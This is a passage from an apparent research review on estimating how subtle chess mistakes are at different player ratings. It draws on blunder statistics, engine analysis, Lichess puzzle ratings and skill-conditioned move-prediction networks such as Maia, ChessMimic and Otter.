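In both collections, the blunder rate fell smoothly as ratings rose and levelled off somewhat at the highest ratings. Anderson and colleagues drew a separate curve for each blunder potential, rounded to the nearest 0.1. The curves were almost parallel on a logarithmic scale, so a given gain in rating cut the blunder rate by about the same proportion whether the blunder potential was high or low.

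Amateurs rated 1200 blundered less often at any given blunder potential than amateurs rated 1800 did when it was 0.2 higher. A rise of 0.2 in blunder potential increased blunders more than an extra 600 rating points reduced them, although an 1800 player will almost always beat a 1200 player. Even players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

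This result roughly limits how steep the curve can be. If the formula holds at each rating, raising the blunder potential from 0.4 to 0.6 multiplies the odds of a blunder by 2.25, so a difference of 600 rating points must change those odds by a smaller factor. Under the Elo formula, a 600-point advantage gives the stronger player odds of about 32 to 1 in the result of a game. On a logarithmic scale, the curve for avoiding a blunder in these endgames is therefore less than a quarter as steep as Elo's. This fits the idea that a small advantage on each decision adds up to a large one over a game.

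The average curve may be shallow partly because it combines positions that can differ greatly in difficulty despite having the same blunder potential. If players learn to handle one position at a rating of about 1200 and another at about 1800, the average curve will rise slowly even if the curve for each position is steep.

The prediction tests support this explanation. Anderson and colleagues trained a program to predict whether an amateur would blunder, using equal numbers of blunders and sound moves so that guessing would be right half the time. Blunder potential alone gave 73% accuracy. Adding counts of the sound moves and blunders available to the player, and to the opponent in reply, raised this to 75%. The two players' ratings alone gave 55% and the time left on the clock 53%, and neither improved the prediction once the program had the measures of difficulty. For the top players,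 accuracy was 77%, again entirely from the measures of difficulty.

Another test held the exact position fixed, using each of the 25 positions in which amateurs had blundered more than 500 times. The players' ratings now gave 62% accuracy on average, time gave 54%, and the two together gave 63%. Rating is thus more informative within a single position than across a mixture of positions, although positions with so many recorded blunders may not be typical.

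The comparison between difficulty and skill also depends on the sample. Most of the amateurs were rated between 1200 and 1800, while blunder potential varied over almost its whole scale. Rating would have predicted blunders much better if the sample had included beginners and grandmasters in equally dangerous positions.

Rating also made less difference when players had almost no time left. With ten seconds left on the clock, blunder rates ranged from about 5% to 7.5% depending on rating. As the clock approached zero, they rose to about 11% at every rating. Having more than ten seconds left made little further difference. Players who thought for more than three seconds about a move blundered over 8% of the time, twice as often as those who moved almost instantly, probably because players think longer about harder positions.

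Anderson and colleagues also tested their idea that a blunder is harder to recognise when few of the opponent's replies punish it. The data supported this in positions with only one sound move, where blunders were more common when few replies punished them. In positions with only one possible blunder, the relationship was reversed, and they had no explanation for this.

The researchers also ran an online quiz, which came closer to measuring judgment rather than play. Each question showed two endgame positions with the players' ratings and clock times, and asked in which position White had gone on to blunder. The 720 participants gave about 6,000 answers, of which 69% were correct, compared with 79% for the prediction program. The quiz did not show White's moves, so it measured how well people could foresee an error, not whether they would object to one they saw.

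### Positions where stronger players err more

Some endgames in the amateur collection occurred thousands of times, so Anderson and colleagues could plot blunder rate against rating for a single position. They expected the rate to fall as rating rose in every position, and in many it did. In several of the most common positions, the rate was about the same at all ratings, and they call these *skill-neutral*. In several others, which they call *skill-anomalous*, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

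The tablebase makes it very unlikely that the falling detection curve comes from a wrong answer key. Nor were the stronger players taking a calculated risk. In each skill-anomalous example, the player to move had a forced win and could not do worse than draw, so giving up the win gained nothing. Anderson and colleagues also checked whether stronger players were just moving faster. They kept only moves on which the player had at least ten seconds left and had spent more than 0.735 seconds, the median for these positions. The data became noisier, but every position stayed in the same category.

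One possible explanation comes from research on how children learn. A child learning English may first say "spoke", then learn the past-tense rule and say "speaked", and later return to "spoke". Similarly, a chess player might learn a rule of thumb that works in most endgames but fails in this one, and so do worse than a weaker player who has never heard of the rule. Anderson and colleagues expect the error rate to fall again at still higher ratings, but they had too few games by very strong players in these positions to check.

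If a detection curve has the same shape, it can cross 50% more than once, in which case the flaw has no single subtlety threshold. A logistic curve fitted to such data would be flat or slope the wrong way, and its estimate of the threshold would be meaningless. These positions may be uncommon, since Anderson and colleagues looked only at the most frequent endgames and did not estimate what share of all positions behave this way. Their work shows that researchers cannot assume a detection curve rises with skill, even in a field with exact answers and good ratings.

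### Inferring skill from moves

Researchers have to rely on an engine's estimates to study whole games. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) used them to infer a player's skill from the quality of the moves, regardless of who won. One advantage is the amount of data, because a 40-move game has one result but about 25 usable decisions after excluding the opening and any moves made when the outcome was clear.

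Their model begins with the engine's evaluation of every reasonable move in a position. Let δ be the amount by which a move falls short of the best one, in pawns, compressed so that a given difference counts for less when one side is far ahead. Each move then receives a weight

y = e^(−(δ/s)^r),

which is 1 for the best move and smaller for worse ones. If p₀ is the chance that the player chooses the best move, the chance of choosing another is p₀^(1/y), and p₀ is set so that all the chances add up to 1. The two adjustable numbers describe the player. Regan and Haworth call s "sensitivity", but it is unrelated to d′, and a smaller s means a better eye for small differences between moves. They call r "consistency", and a larger r means fewer big mistakes.

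They fitted the model to tournament games in which both players were rated close to the same round number, from 1600 to 2700. The fitted s fell from 0.168 at 1600 to 0.080 at 2700, apart from a small rise between 1800 and 1900. Values from the 1970s and 1990s were nearly the same as those from 2006–2009, which is evidence that a given rating reflected the same level of skill throughout those thirty years.

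The fitted formula again implies that errors decline only gradually as rating rises. In an equal position with only two legal moves, one of them a pawn worse than the other, a player rated 1600 would choose the worse move about 21% of the time and a player rated 2700 about 10% of the time. These rates average over mistakes that anyone could see and mistakes that almost nobody could, because the model at this stage did not account for how hard the difference was to see.

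Regan's method later became the standard way to look for computer cheating in chess, according to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026), and the international chess federation FIDE uses it. The test counts how often a player chose the engine's top move and subtracts the number that the model predicts for someone with that rating. It then divides the difference by its standard deviation and flags the player if the result exceeds about 4. If the model is right, an honest player has roughly a 1 in 30,000 chance of being flagged, so screening 100,000 honest performances would flag about three.

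### Can a weaker engine judge stronger players?

Regan and Haworth's engine, Rybka 3, played at an estimated 2650 to 2700 at the depth they used, about the level of the best players in their data. An earlier study, by Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko in 2006, used Crafty, an engine rated about 2620 and weaker than many of the players it evaluated. They compared fourteen world champions by the average difference between Crafty's evaluations of the move the champion played and the move Crafty rated best. José Raúl Capablanca, who won the title in 1921, had the smallest average difference.

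In *Computer analysis of world champions*, the computer scientist Søren Riis (2006) strongly objected that the method measured which champion played most like Crafty. In one game Garry Kasparov had played a winning bishop move, possibly the only one, yet Crafty marked it down by more than two pawns and did not rank it among its 20 best moves. Riis also argued that stronger engines would not solve the problem. If a position is a draw with perfect play, every move that keeps the draw is equally good in theory, and the best one in practice depends on the opponent.

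Other readers had objected more simply that Crafty was weaker than the players it was judging. Guid and Bratko answered those readers with a short calculation, which Guid (2010), in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, sets out in full. Suppose that a player finds the best move with probability p and the engine finds it with probability q, that there are N inferior moves, and that anyone who errs is equally likely to choose each of these. If their errors are independent, the engine will agree with the player's move with probability

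pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/N.

Suppose three players find the best move in 90%, 80% and 70% of positions, an engine finds it in 70%, and each position has ten inferior moves. The engine's choices then match the players' on 63%, 57% and 50% of moves. These figures are far below the players' true accuracy, but they rank the players correctly, and the player of the engine's own strength has no advantage. With enough positions, any engine that does better than random guessing will produce the correct ranking.

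The calculation does not settle Riis's objection, because it assumes that errors are independent, and they would not be if some champions played more like Crafty than others. In an extreme case, the 80% player might err only where the engine errs and always choose the same wrong move. The engine would then agree with that player on 90% of moves and rank them far above the best player.

In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko report results from Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3, which are stronger engines than Crafty. At every search depth, all three ranked Capablanca above a control group of other champions, the control group above Max Euwe, and Euwe above Wilhelm Steinitz. Crafty gave the same order even when it searched only two or three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. The rankings of champions with similar scores varied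 by engine. Anatoly Karpov scored better than Kasparov under Crafty but worse under Rybka 3, and Bobby Fischer scored much better under Rybka 3 than under Crafty. Guid found that the differences were statistically reliable for 53% of the pairs of champions.

A stable ranking could still be wrong if every engine shares the same bias. Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta point out in *Chess Performance Benchmarking* that the average difference favours players who steer towards quiet positions, where good moves are easier to find. Guid and Bratko accept that Capablanca tended to do this, and they consider adjusting for difficulty an unsolved problem. Difficulty can have a large effect. At Montreal in 1979, Karpov finished joint first but played Rybka 3's top move only 49.9% of the time, the lowest share of the ten players. The average in world championship games was 57.5%. Regan's model, which accounts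 for the alternatives in each position, predicted 51.1% for a player of world championship standard facing Karpov's positions, so Karpov played about as well as expected in unusually difficult positions.

A weak engine that ranks players correctly may still be poor at detecting individual errors. In Guid and Bratko's example, the engine flags 97% of the best player's bad moves but also 30% of that player's good ones, and only about a quarter of the moves it flags are bad. The ranking, which averages over many moves, is still correct because the engine wrongly flags the same share of every player's good moves. That averaging does not help someone who has to decide whether a particular move was a mistake.

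### Search depth as a measure of subtlety

Kasparov's bishop move looked bad to Crafty because its merits appear only after a long search. Many mistakes instead look good until the engine searches deeply enough. An engine first scores all the moves by looking one move ahead, then two, then three, counting each side's moves separately. The depth at which it stops preferring a bad move could therefore measure how subtle the mistake is.

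Regan's *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) gives an example from the 2008 world championship match, in which Vladimir Kramnik captured a pawn with his knight and soon had to resign against Viswanathan Anand. A beginner might dismiss the capture because Black's queen can take the knight. An experienced player sees that White then attacks the queen and another piece along the same line, and comes out a pawn ahead. The engine Stockfish also favored the capture at depths 9 to 14. Its evaluation changed at depth 15, when it found Anand's winning reply, a knight move five turns later.

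The example also suggests how detection rates could dip between the beginner and exceptional levels. Beginners would object to Kramnik's move for a bad reason, good players would approve of it, and only an exceptional player would object for the right reason. A study that asked only whether the move was a mistake would count the beginners' objections as correct detections.

Biswas and Regan, in *Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge*, measured such changes of verdict with a quantity they call *swing*. At each depth, they take how far the move falls short of the best move, subtract its shortfall at the final depth of 19, and add up the differences. A move with a large positive swing is better than it first looks, and one with a large negative swing is a trap, worse than it first looks. When the best move had a swing below 1, players rated 2200 found it 62% of the time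 and those rated 2700 found it 72% of the time. When its swing was between 4 and 5, the figures were 21% and 29%.

As in the endgames, the position mattered more than the rating. In both groups of positions, the extra 500 rating points multiplied the odds of finding the best move by only about 1.5, compared with almost 18 for the result of a game. However, another move is often nearly as good as the one an engine ranks first, so these figures understate how much better strong players are at avoiding real errors.

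Regan and Biswas then looked only at mistakes, in more than 17,500 games played between 2010 and 2014 by opponents with similar ratings. For players at each level from 1300 to 2800, they averaged the engine's scores for the bad moves and for the best alternatives at every depth. The bad moves scored better on average at shallow depths, but the best moves overtook them at some greater depth. This crossover depth rose with rating, from close to zero for novices to slightly above 10 for the best players, and two different engines showed the same trend. Stronger players therefore make subtler mistakes, on average, as well as fewer of them. Seeing further may not be the only reason, since their equally strong opponents also set them deeper problems.

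Regan had first modeled depth as the number of moves a player typically looks ahead, but the fits were unstable and sometimes gave strong players a depth near zero. Biswas's approach worked better because it treated depth as a property of the position, which may give a player a reason to stop looking. Kramnik had no reason to doubt his capture while the line still seemed to win a pawn.

Search depth is useful for studying detection because it measures each flaw's subtlety before any human has looked at it. But depth is not a human rating, and the same depth can mean different things in different engines, so a researcher would have to show the flaws to people to establish how depth relates to the subtlety threshold. Weakening an engine until it misses the flaw is no substitute for testing people. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) explains that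 Stockfish imitates a lower rating by searching less deeply and adding a random bias to its choice, so its errors differ from those of people. Neural networks trained on human games are more promising.

### Puzzle ratings

Chess websites estimate the difficulty of positions from human attempts. On Lichess, each attempt at a puzzle counts as a game between the solver and the puzzle. If the solver succeeds, the solver's rating rises and the puzzle's rating falls. If the solver fails, the opposite happens. The site uses Glicko-2, a refinement of Elo that also tracks the uncertainty of each rating. After many attempts, the puzzle's rating settles near the rating of solvers who succeed half the time.

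A Lichess puzzle's rating is very close to a subtlety threshold. The flaws are natural, because Lichess takes its puzzles from games on the site, typically from positions in which a player has just made a mistake. The solver has to find the reply that punishes the mistake, and usually several further moves, each of which is the only good one. A puzzle rated 1600 therefore contains a mistake that solvers with a puzzle rating of 1600 can exploit about half the time.

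Solving a puzzle is harder than noticing a mistake in one way, because a solver who sees the opponent's blunder at once still fails if they get the third move wrong. It is easier in another way, because the solver knows there is something to find. During a game, most of the opponent's moves are not blunders, and a player has to decide whether a position deserves a long search. A puzzle solver doesn't have to make that decision, so they can keep looking until something works and rule out any quiet move that leaves the position roughly as it was.

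In signal detection terms, a puzzle set contains only flawed items, so it has no false-alarm rate, and a puzzle rating cannot be placed on a detection curve without further data. A solver who suspects a winning combination in every position would lose nothing on puzzles, but would waste time and make unsound sacrifices in real games.

Researchers could measure the effect of the announcement by mixing puzzles with ordinary positions in which there is nothing to find, and first asking players whether the last move was a mistake. An easier method would use the original games, which are public, to compare how often solvers find a puzzle's first move with how often the opponents in those games found it, for puzzles of similar rating and players of similar skill. The comparison would be imperfect, since players in a game have a time limit and their own plans.

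Solvers earn puzzle ratings against puzzles and game ratings against people, so the same person's two ratings can differ by hundreds of points. The Glicko-2 formula, like Elo's, assumes a curve for how the success rate rises with the solver's rating, and the ratings alone do not show whether the rise is that steep on a given puzzle. Lichess also tends to offer solvers puzzles near their own level. This efficiently finds the rating at which half of solvers succeed, but it provides few attempts by much weaker and much stronger players, which are needed to measure the lowest and highest success rates.

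## Chess models that imitate players of a given rating

A *skill-conditioned move model* is a neural network trained on recorded games to predict the move a human of a given rating would play. Researchers can give it the same position at many rating settings and see at which ratings its predictions change. This could let them estimate how hard any chess mistake is to see, without recruiting anyone. A Lichess puzzle needs many attempts before its rating is stable, and most mistakes never become puzzles.

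### From Maia to Maia-3

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, versions of Stockfish weakened by limiting their search depth matched only 33% to 41% of human moves. Every version predicted the moves of players rated 1900 better than those of players rated 1100.

The paper's alternative was Maia, a set of nine networks. Each learned from 12 million games between players in a single 100-point rating band, and the bands ranged from 1100 to 1900. The networks do not search ahead, because search made their predictions of human moves worse. Each network predicted moves best for players rated close to those it had learned from, and the highest accuracy was about 53%.

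Maia-2 replaced the nine networks with one in 2024. It takes both players' ratings as inputs, sorted into 11 groups from below 1100 to 2000 and above. It matched 53.3% of players' moves, averaged over three broad skill levels, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia network.

The current version is Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) present in *Chessformer*. On a standard set of 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game, Maia-3 matched the player's move 57.1% of the time and Maia-2 52.0%. Maia-3 also takes the seven preceding positions as input, accepts any rating instead of a rating group, and has a second output that predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The project's website, Maia Chess, lists Maia-3's rating range as 600 to 2600 on the Lichess scale.

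Two other systems from 2026 also take the players' clocks as input. *ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026) has separate small networks for the move, the thinking time and the result of the game in each of 14 rating bands. On 96% of the standard set, it matched 56.2% of moves, compared with 57.3% for the largest Maia-3 network, which has about eight times as many parameters. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) is a single network that takes the last 20 moves and the time remaining as input. It matched 55.2% of moves in a different set of slower games, so its score is not directly comparable with the others. A version without the clock scored 2.4 points lower, and one without the clock or the earlier moves scored another 5.2 points lower.

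A network that matches 57% of moves could still be modelling players accurately, because players of the same rating choose different moves in the same position. If 40% of players at some level choose the most popular move in a position, even a perfect model can match only 40% of their moves there. Weaker players are also less predictable. Johnson found that, on 4.8 million positions from April 2026, the largest Maia-3 network matched 51% of moves by players rated below 1000 and 62% of those by players rated 2200 or more.

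All these networks predict what people will play or how their games will end, and none predicts whether people will object to a move. To simulate an evaluator, a researcher has to convert one of these predictions into a judgment. The researcher can do this in at least three ways, using the chance that the simulated player would play the bad move, the fall in win probability after the move, or the chance that the player would find the refutation.

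### The chance of playing the bad move

The simplest way to estimate the probability of detection is to subtract from 1 the probability that a player of the evaluator's rating would have played the bad move. This measures how often players avoid an error. For example, if a network gives Black's capture of the queen in the opening trap a probability of 85% at a rating of 1000, simulated evaluators at that rating avoid the capture 15% of the time.

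This rule produces many false alarms, because players often divide among several good moves. In a quiet position with five equally popular sound moves, each has a probability of 20%, so the simulated evaluator would object to each of them 80% of the time. A better rule compares the move with the most popular one and flags it only if it is, for example, less than a tenth as likely. The researcher can test the rule on sound moves and adjust the cut-off at each rating until it flags 5% of them, the false-alarm rate stated for the detection curve. The rule will still flag some brilliant moves that few players would think of, but human evaluators may object to those too.

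### The fall in win probability

If the network also predicts results, a researcher can set both players to the evaluator's rating, compare the player's expected score before and after the move, and count a large fall as an objection. This seems to measure whether the evaluator notices the flaw, since the simulated evaluator rates the position lower after the move.

The comparison can understate a common mistake, because the prediction made before the move already allows for it. Suppose that 85% of players at some rating choose the bad move and go on to score 30%, while the other 15% choose the best move and score 60%. Their expected score before moving is 34.5%. The bad move lowers it by only 4.5 points, even though the best move would have scored 30 points more. Comparing the position after the bad move with the position after the best one avoids this problem.

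A harder problem is that the prediction reflects the results of many games, including consequences that nobody at that level foresaw. Beginners who capture the queen in the opening trap may often be checkmated two moves later. An accurate network would then give Black a high probability of losing at a rating of 1000, although a beginner watching the game would approve of the capture. The fall in win probability is therefore closer to a measure of how much a mistake hurts players of that rating than of whether they would notice it. The code page for CSSLab's *Maia-3* describes the model's win, draw and loss values as "human-game outcome predictions".

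Some networks also predict game results poorly. Kumar S reports that Otter's result predictions hardly improved during training. Johnson tested ChessMimic and Maia-2 on pairs of positions, one won by the player to move and one lost. ChessMimic gave the won position the higher expected score 78% of the time, and Maia-2 did so 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

The figure for Maia-2 is suspiciously low, because a simple formula based on the pieces, ratings and clocks reached 71%. In one of Johnson's examples, Maia-2 gave Black an expected score of 100% when Black was about to be checkmated. Overall, players scored about 54% in the positions where Maia-2 gave them the worst chances, and about 55% where it gave them the best. This pattern would be likely if the network gave White's chances but the test used them as the chances of the player to move, since the predictions would then be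 reversed whenever it was Black's turn. This explanation is a conjecture, but it should be checked before anyone concludes that Maia-2 cannot predict results.

### The chance of finding the refutation

The remaining conversion measures exploiting. It starts from the position after the bad move and takes the probability that a player of the evaluator's rating would find the reply that punishes it. Its advantage over puzzle ratings is that the network was trained on ordinary games, where players had no hint that there was anything to find.

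Johnson gave ChessMimic and Maia-2 the same 74,424 Lichess puzzles at many rating settings and counted how often each model's most likely move matched the first move of the solution. ChessMimic's score rose from 53% in the band below 1000 to 65% in the next band and 77% in the highest. Maia-2's score rose only from 64% to 66%. ChessMimic's jump between the two lowest bands may reflect real differences between players, but Johnson points out that the network for the lowest band was trained on few difficult tactical positions.

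These averages hide large differences between kinds of refutation, as Johnson's figures for ChessMimic show.

| Kind of refutation | 1000–1100 | 1500–1600 | 2100–2200 | 2200 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate in one move | 85% | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Pin | 50% | 58% | 66% | 69% |
| In-between move | 30% | 44% | 59% | 63% |
| Sacrifice | 28% | 32% | 39% | 43% |

An in-between move delays an expected recapture to make a stronger threat first. The success rate for these moves passes 50% at a rating of about 1800. The rate for sacrifices never reaches 50%, while the rate for checkmates in one is far above 50% even at the lowest rating. The direction of these differences is at least plausible, since an in-between move requires a player to question a recapture that would normally be automatic.

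A player can find the right reply without noticing the mistake, because the reply may be a routine recapture. The first reply can also be easy when the full refutation is hard. Anand's winning knight move came five turns after Kramnik's losing capture, so the chance of finding the first reply is a poor measure of how subtle that mistake was. For a long refutation, the researcher can use the network to estimate the chance of finding each move in the line and multiply these chances.

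None of the three conversions measures whether an evaluator can say what is wrong, since the networks output moves and probabilities without reasons.

### A worked example from Maia-2

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) contains figures that can illustrate the avoidance conversion. The researchers collected transitional positions, where Maia-2 switches once from inferior moves to the best one as the rating setting rises. They kept those in which its move at the lowest setting was a blunder, meaning a move that lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. There were about 1.15 million such positions, and they tested Maia-2 on those that involved one of 71 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece on a particular square.

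| Rating setting | Positions where Maia-2 picks the best move |
|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% |

The 50% point lies between the second and third bands, whose midpoints are about 1300 and 1500. Assuming a straight line between them, it is at

1300 + 200 × (50 − 44.3) / (62.1 − 44.3) ≈ 1364.

In each selected position, Maia-2's most likely move changes from wrong to right exactly once, so the curve for one position is a vertical step. The percentage at each setting is the share of positions where that change has already occurred. The apparent subtlety threshold of about 1360 is therefore the typical rating at which Maia-2 switches, with about half of the positions switching earlier and half later, and not the threshold of any single flaw. How steeply the percentages rise in the table depends on how widely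 the switching points are spread, and does not show how quickly people learn to avoid any one of these blunders.

The selection of positions also makes the rise steeper, because it includes only positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at its lowest setting and right at its highest. The lowest band's score of 14.4% is the average of 0% at the setting below 1100 and about 29% at the 1100–1199 setting.

Suppose that, out of 100 positions, a network gets 60 right at every skill setting, gets 20 wrong at every setting, and switches once from wrong to right on the other 20 as the setting rises. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 80% on the full set, but from 0% to 100% on the 20 positions where it switches. Selecting only such positions can have a large effect on real data too. On Johnson's puzzles, which nobody had chosen for a difference between skill levels, Maia-2's accuracy rose by only about 2 points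 over its whole range of skill settings.

The selection therefore also rules out a comparison with the human data on endgames. Between the bands centred on 1300 and 1900, Maia-2's odds of picking the best move rise about two-thirds as steeply as the Elo formula predicts. In Anderson and colleagues' endgames, the odds of avoiding a blunder rose less than a quarter as steeply as predicted. This does not mean that skill matters more in the positions from *Playing Dumb*, because positions that showed no difference between settings had been removed.

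Like a set of puzzles, the table gives no false-alarm rate, because every position in it contains a blunder to avoid. A detection curve would need that rate and a separate detection probability for each flaw at each rating.

### A blogger's attempt to rate mistakes

*Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance* (jk_182, 2024) describes a Lichess blogger's attempt to use the original Maia networks to give individual mistakes a rating. The plan was to show each position to all nine networks and find the highest-rated one that would still make the mistake. If the networks up to 1400 chose the wrong move and those from 1500 up chose the right one, it would be a 1400-level mistake.

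In most positions, either all the networks made the mistake or none did. Sometimes a lower-rated network found the right move that higher-rated ones missed. To investigate, jk_182 tested three networks on 20,552 puzzles, each of which people had attempted at least 20,000 times, and calculated the puzzle rating that matched each network's results.

| Network | First move correct | Whole solution correct |
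|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1411 | 1336 |
| Maia 1500 | 1434 | 1362 |
| Maia 1900 | 1435 | 1363 |

The networks imitated players rated 800 points apart, but the networks' own puzzle ratings differed by less than 30 points. The blogger concluded that the networks could not be used to classify mistakes. Another Lichess post, *A new kind of puzzles*, uses almost the same method to choose practice positions, and labels each position with the lowest rating whose Maia network avoids the blunder. It assumes that a human at a given level would play the move picked by the network for that level.

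That assumption is the likely source of much of the trouble, because a network's most likely move is in effect the most popular move among players at that level. Networks for two levels will therefore choose different moves only when the most popular move differs between those levels. Suppose that 45% of players rated 1100 find the right move in a position, 30% make a tempting mistake, and the rest are split among several other moves. At 1900, 80% find the right move. Both networks will pick the right move, although 55% of the 1100 players get it wrong. If the tempting mistake is instead the most popular choice at both levels, both networks will make it, even if far fewer players do so at 1900.

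The original Maia paper found that the 1100 and 1900 networks picked the same move in 65% of positions. In many of the other positions, they may have disagreed about which of two reasonable moves was more popular, which would not help to rate a mistake.

The voting effect is probably not the whole explanation. ChessMimic's puzzle scores also came from its most likely move, yet they rose by about 11 points from the 1000–1100 band to the highest. Its networks also differ more in playing strength than Maia's do. ChessMimic's 2000 network finished about 650 rating points above its 1200 network in a 1,000-game match, while jk_182 found that the Maia 1100 and 1900 accounts on Lichess had ratings within 200 points of each other. Part of the small gap was therefore due to limitations of the older networks. The lack of search may also have lowered the 1900 network's puzzle scores, because a player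 of that strength would calculate several moves ahead.

### Using all the predicted probabilities

Using the probability of every move, instead of only the most likely one, corrects the voting effect. In the example above, the right move then has a probability of 45% at 1100 and 80% at 1900, so the difference between the levels reappears. The researcher can read these probabilities directly for a single move. For a whole game or a long refutation, it is more useful to sample, which means the program chooses each move at random according to its predicted probability.

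Two settings in Maia-3's code affect how it samples moves. At a *temperature* of 0, the program always plays the most likely move, and at 1 it uses the predicted probabilities unchanged. *Top-p* restricts the choice to the most likely moves that together reach a chosen total probability, such as 90%. This removes rare moves, including many of the blunders needed to study errors. Both settings should be 1 for a simulated evaluator.

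In one of Johnson's experiments, reducing the player's clock from two minutes to one second changed ChessMimic's most likely move in only about a fifth of positions. But the most likely move's average probability fell from 55% to 47%, and much of the difference went to worse moves. The average loss per move, weighted by each move's probability, rose from 88 to 116 centipawns. A player's rating might similarly change the chance of a mistake in many positions without changing the most likely move.

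Simulating an evaluator with these newer networks also requires choosing a clock setting. A generous setting seems appropriate for someone who is only judging the moves, but the networks have mostly learned from quick decisions. About 86% of the blitz moves in Johnson's data took less than half a minute. An evaluator with ten minutes to examine a single move may therefore find far more than the simulation predicts, even with a generous setting.

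### Whether the probabilities of blunders are right

Using all the probabilities helps only if they are accurate, and they are most likely to be inaccurate for blunders. Kumar S writes that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders, as do all earlier models of human play. Otter tends to favour a sensible move even where the player went on to blunder. Kumar S's explanation is that blunders are rare and so have little influence on training.

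A network can predict too few blunders for either of two reasons. Suppose 5% of players blunder in a certain position. An accurate network gives the blunder a probability of 5%, so taking only the most likely move always leaves it out, but sampling moves according to their probabilities produces it at the right rate. If the network gives the blunder only 2%, the probability itself is wrong, and sampling will also produce too few blunders.

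The published accuracy figures don't distinguish these cases. Both *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* and *Maia-2* report that their networks predict human moves less accurately as the quality of those moves falls. Accuracy would fall even if the networks' probabilities were perfect, because players make many different mistakes. A better test would collect all the bad moves that a network gave a probability of about 5% and check, at each rating, whether players chose them 5% of the time.

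If the network underpredicts blunders, the simulated players avoid too many mistakes, and the subtlety thresholds will be too low. A constant error would be fairly easy to correct by comparing the predictions with recorded games. An error that varied with rating would also distort the slope of the curve. For example, a network that underpredicted blunders only by weak players would make skill appear less important than it is.

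### Jumps between rating levels

A detection curve also requires predictions at neighbouring ratings to be consistent. The nine original networks were trained separately, so one might predict the correct move where the network for the next rating up did not. *Maia-2* measured consistency by counting the positions in which the probability of the correct move rose at every step in rating. These made up 1% of positions for the original networks and 27% for Maia-2. A looser test counted transitional positions, which made up about 17% and 22% respectively.

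The stricter test may make the predictions look worse than they are, because a dip of a tenth of a percentage point is enough to fail it. Only large dips matter much to someone fitting a smooth curve through all the settings, and the percentages don't distinguish them from small ones. Like Maia, ChessMimic has a separate network for each rating band, but Johnson trained one network from scratch and adapted the others from it, which should make neighbouring networks more alike than Maia's were.

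Some dips may also be correct, since stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones in the endgames that Anderson and colleagues called skill-anomalous. Tang, Jiao and colleagues designed Maia-2 to encourage smooth changes without enforcing them, so that it wouldn't hide real differences like these. The endgames would be a good test of whether they succeeded, because the human blunder rate at each rating is known for the exact position. A network that predicted steady improvement with rating in all of them would have missed these differences.

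The range of ratings also limits which flaws these networks can match to a skill level. Maia-2 treats everyone rated 2000 or more as a single group, so it cannot distinguish a mistake that most players rated 2300 would see from one that only a world champion would. ChessMimic has a single network for everyone rated 2200 or more, but that network takes the player's rating as an input, so its predictions can vary within that group.

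### What Maia-2 retains at a low rating setting

Jiao and colleagues investigated whether Maia-2 makes a weak player's mistakes at low rating settings because it has less information about the position or because it uses the same information differently. They defined 172 concepts that a program can check exactly from the board, such as whether a piece has more attackers than defenders, whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once, or whether a player can capture the enemy queen. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from Maia-2's internal activity whether a concept is present.

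The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy was nearly the same at every rating setting. Guessing would have scored 50%, because each concept was present in half of the test positions. Probes trained at the highest setting were about 93% accurate at the lowest. So when Maia-2 imitates a weak player who leaves a piece undefended, its internal activity usually still encodes the threat to that piece.

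The researchers next tested whether the network could use this information to choose better moves. They retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal activity into a choice of move, separately for each concept. In new positions involving the same concept, accuracy in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they trained the layer only on activity from the highest setting. Training the layer on one concept did not generally help with the others, so the retraining had not simply produced a stronger player.

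These results cover only features visible on the current board, not the ability to calculate several moves ahead. However, *Maia-2* reported that probes recovered Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position more accurately at higher rating settings. The low settings may therefore preserve individual facts about the board but summarize less accurately which side is better.

Human beginners may have a similar gap between what they know and what they do. Someone who leaves a bishop undefended may see the threat immediately when asked whether the bishop is safe. The probes cannot show whether Maia-2 resembles people here, because the study did not test any human players.

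The finding matters most for anyone who wants to train Maia-2 itself to flag bad moves. At a setting of 1100, the retrained network could draw on information that real 1100 players lack or fail to use, so it might detect far more mistakes than they would, even if Maia-2 imitates their moves well.

### What a comparison with human judgments would have to show

No published study appears to have compared these simulated evaluators with people judging the same moves. The research on Maia, ChessMimic and Otter compares predictions with the moves people played, the results of their games, or the solutions to puzzles. *Maia-2* includes an experiment with human opponents, but it measured how often they asked for a rematch, which was 41.2% of the time against Maia-2 and 40.3% against the original Maia.

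A direct test would be to show players of known ratings a mixture of flawed and sound moves and ask whether each move was a mistake. The researchers would set the cut-offs for the simulated evaluators on one set of moves, then predict the human hit rates on another set at the same false-alarm rate. They could test all three conversions on the same answers. If the chance of finding the refutation predicted players' objections better than the chance of avoiding the mistake did, that would suggest that players judge a move mainly by looking for a way to punish it.

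Engine measurements, such as the size of the engine's loss and the search depth at which it rejects the move, can already partly separate obvious mistakes from subtle ones. The predictions would need to rank the flaws better than these measurements do. They should also reproduce the slope of the human curves, because a network could rank every flaw correctly and still be wrong about how much better a reviewer rated 1900 would do than one rated 1500.

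Such a study would need many participants to measure the threshold of any single flaw. With 100 players in a rating group and a true hit rate of 50%, the measured rate would usually fall between about 40% and 60%. That corresponds to an uncertainty of about 70 rating points in either direction if the curve has Elo's slope, or about 140 points if it is half as steep.

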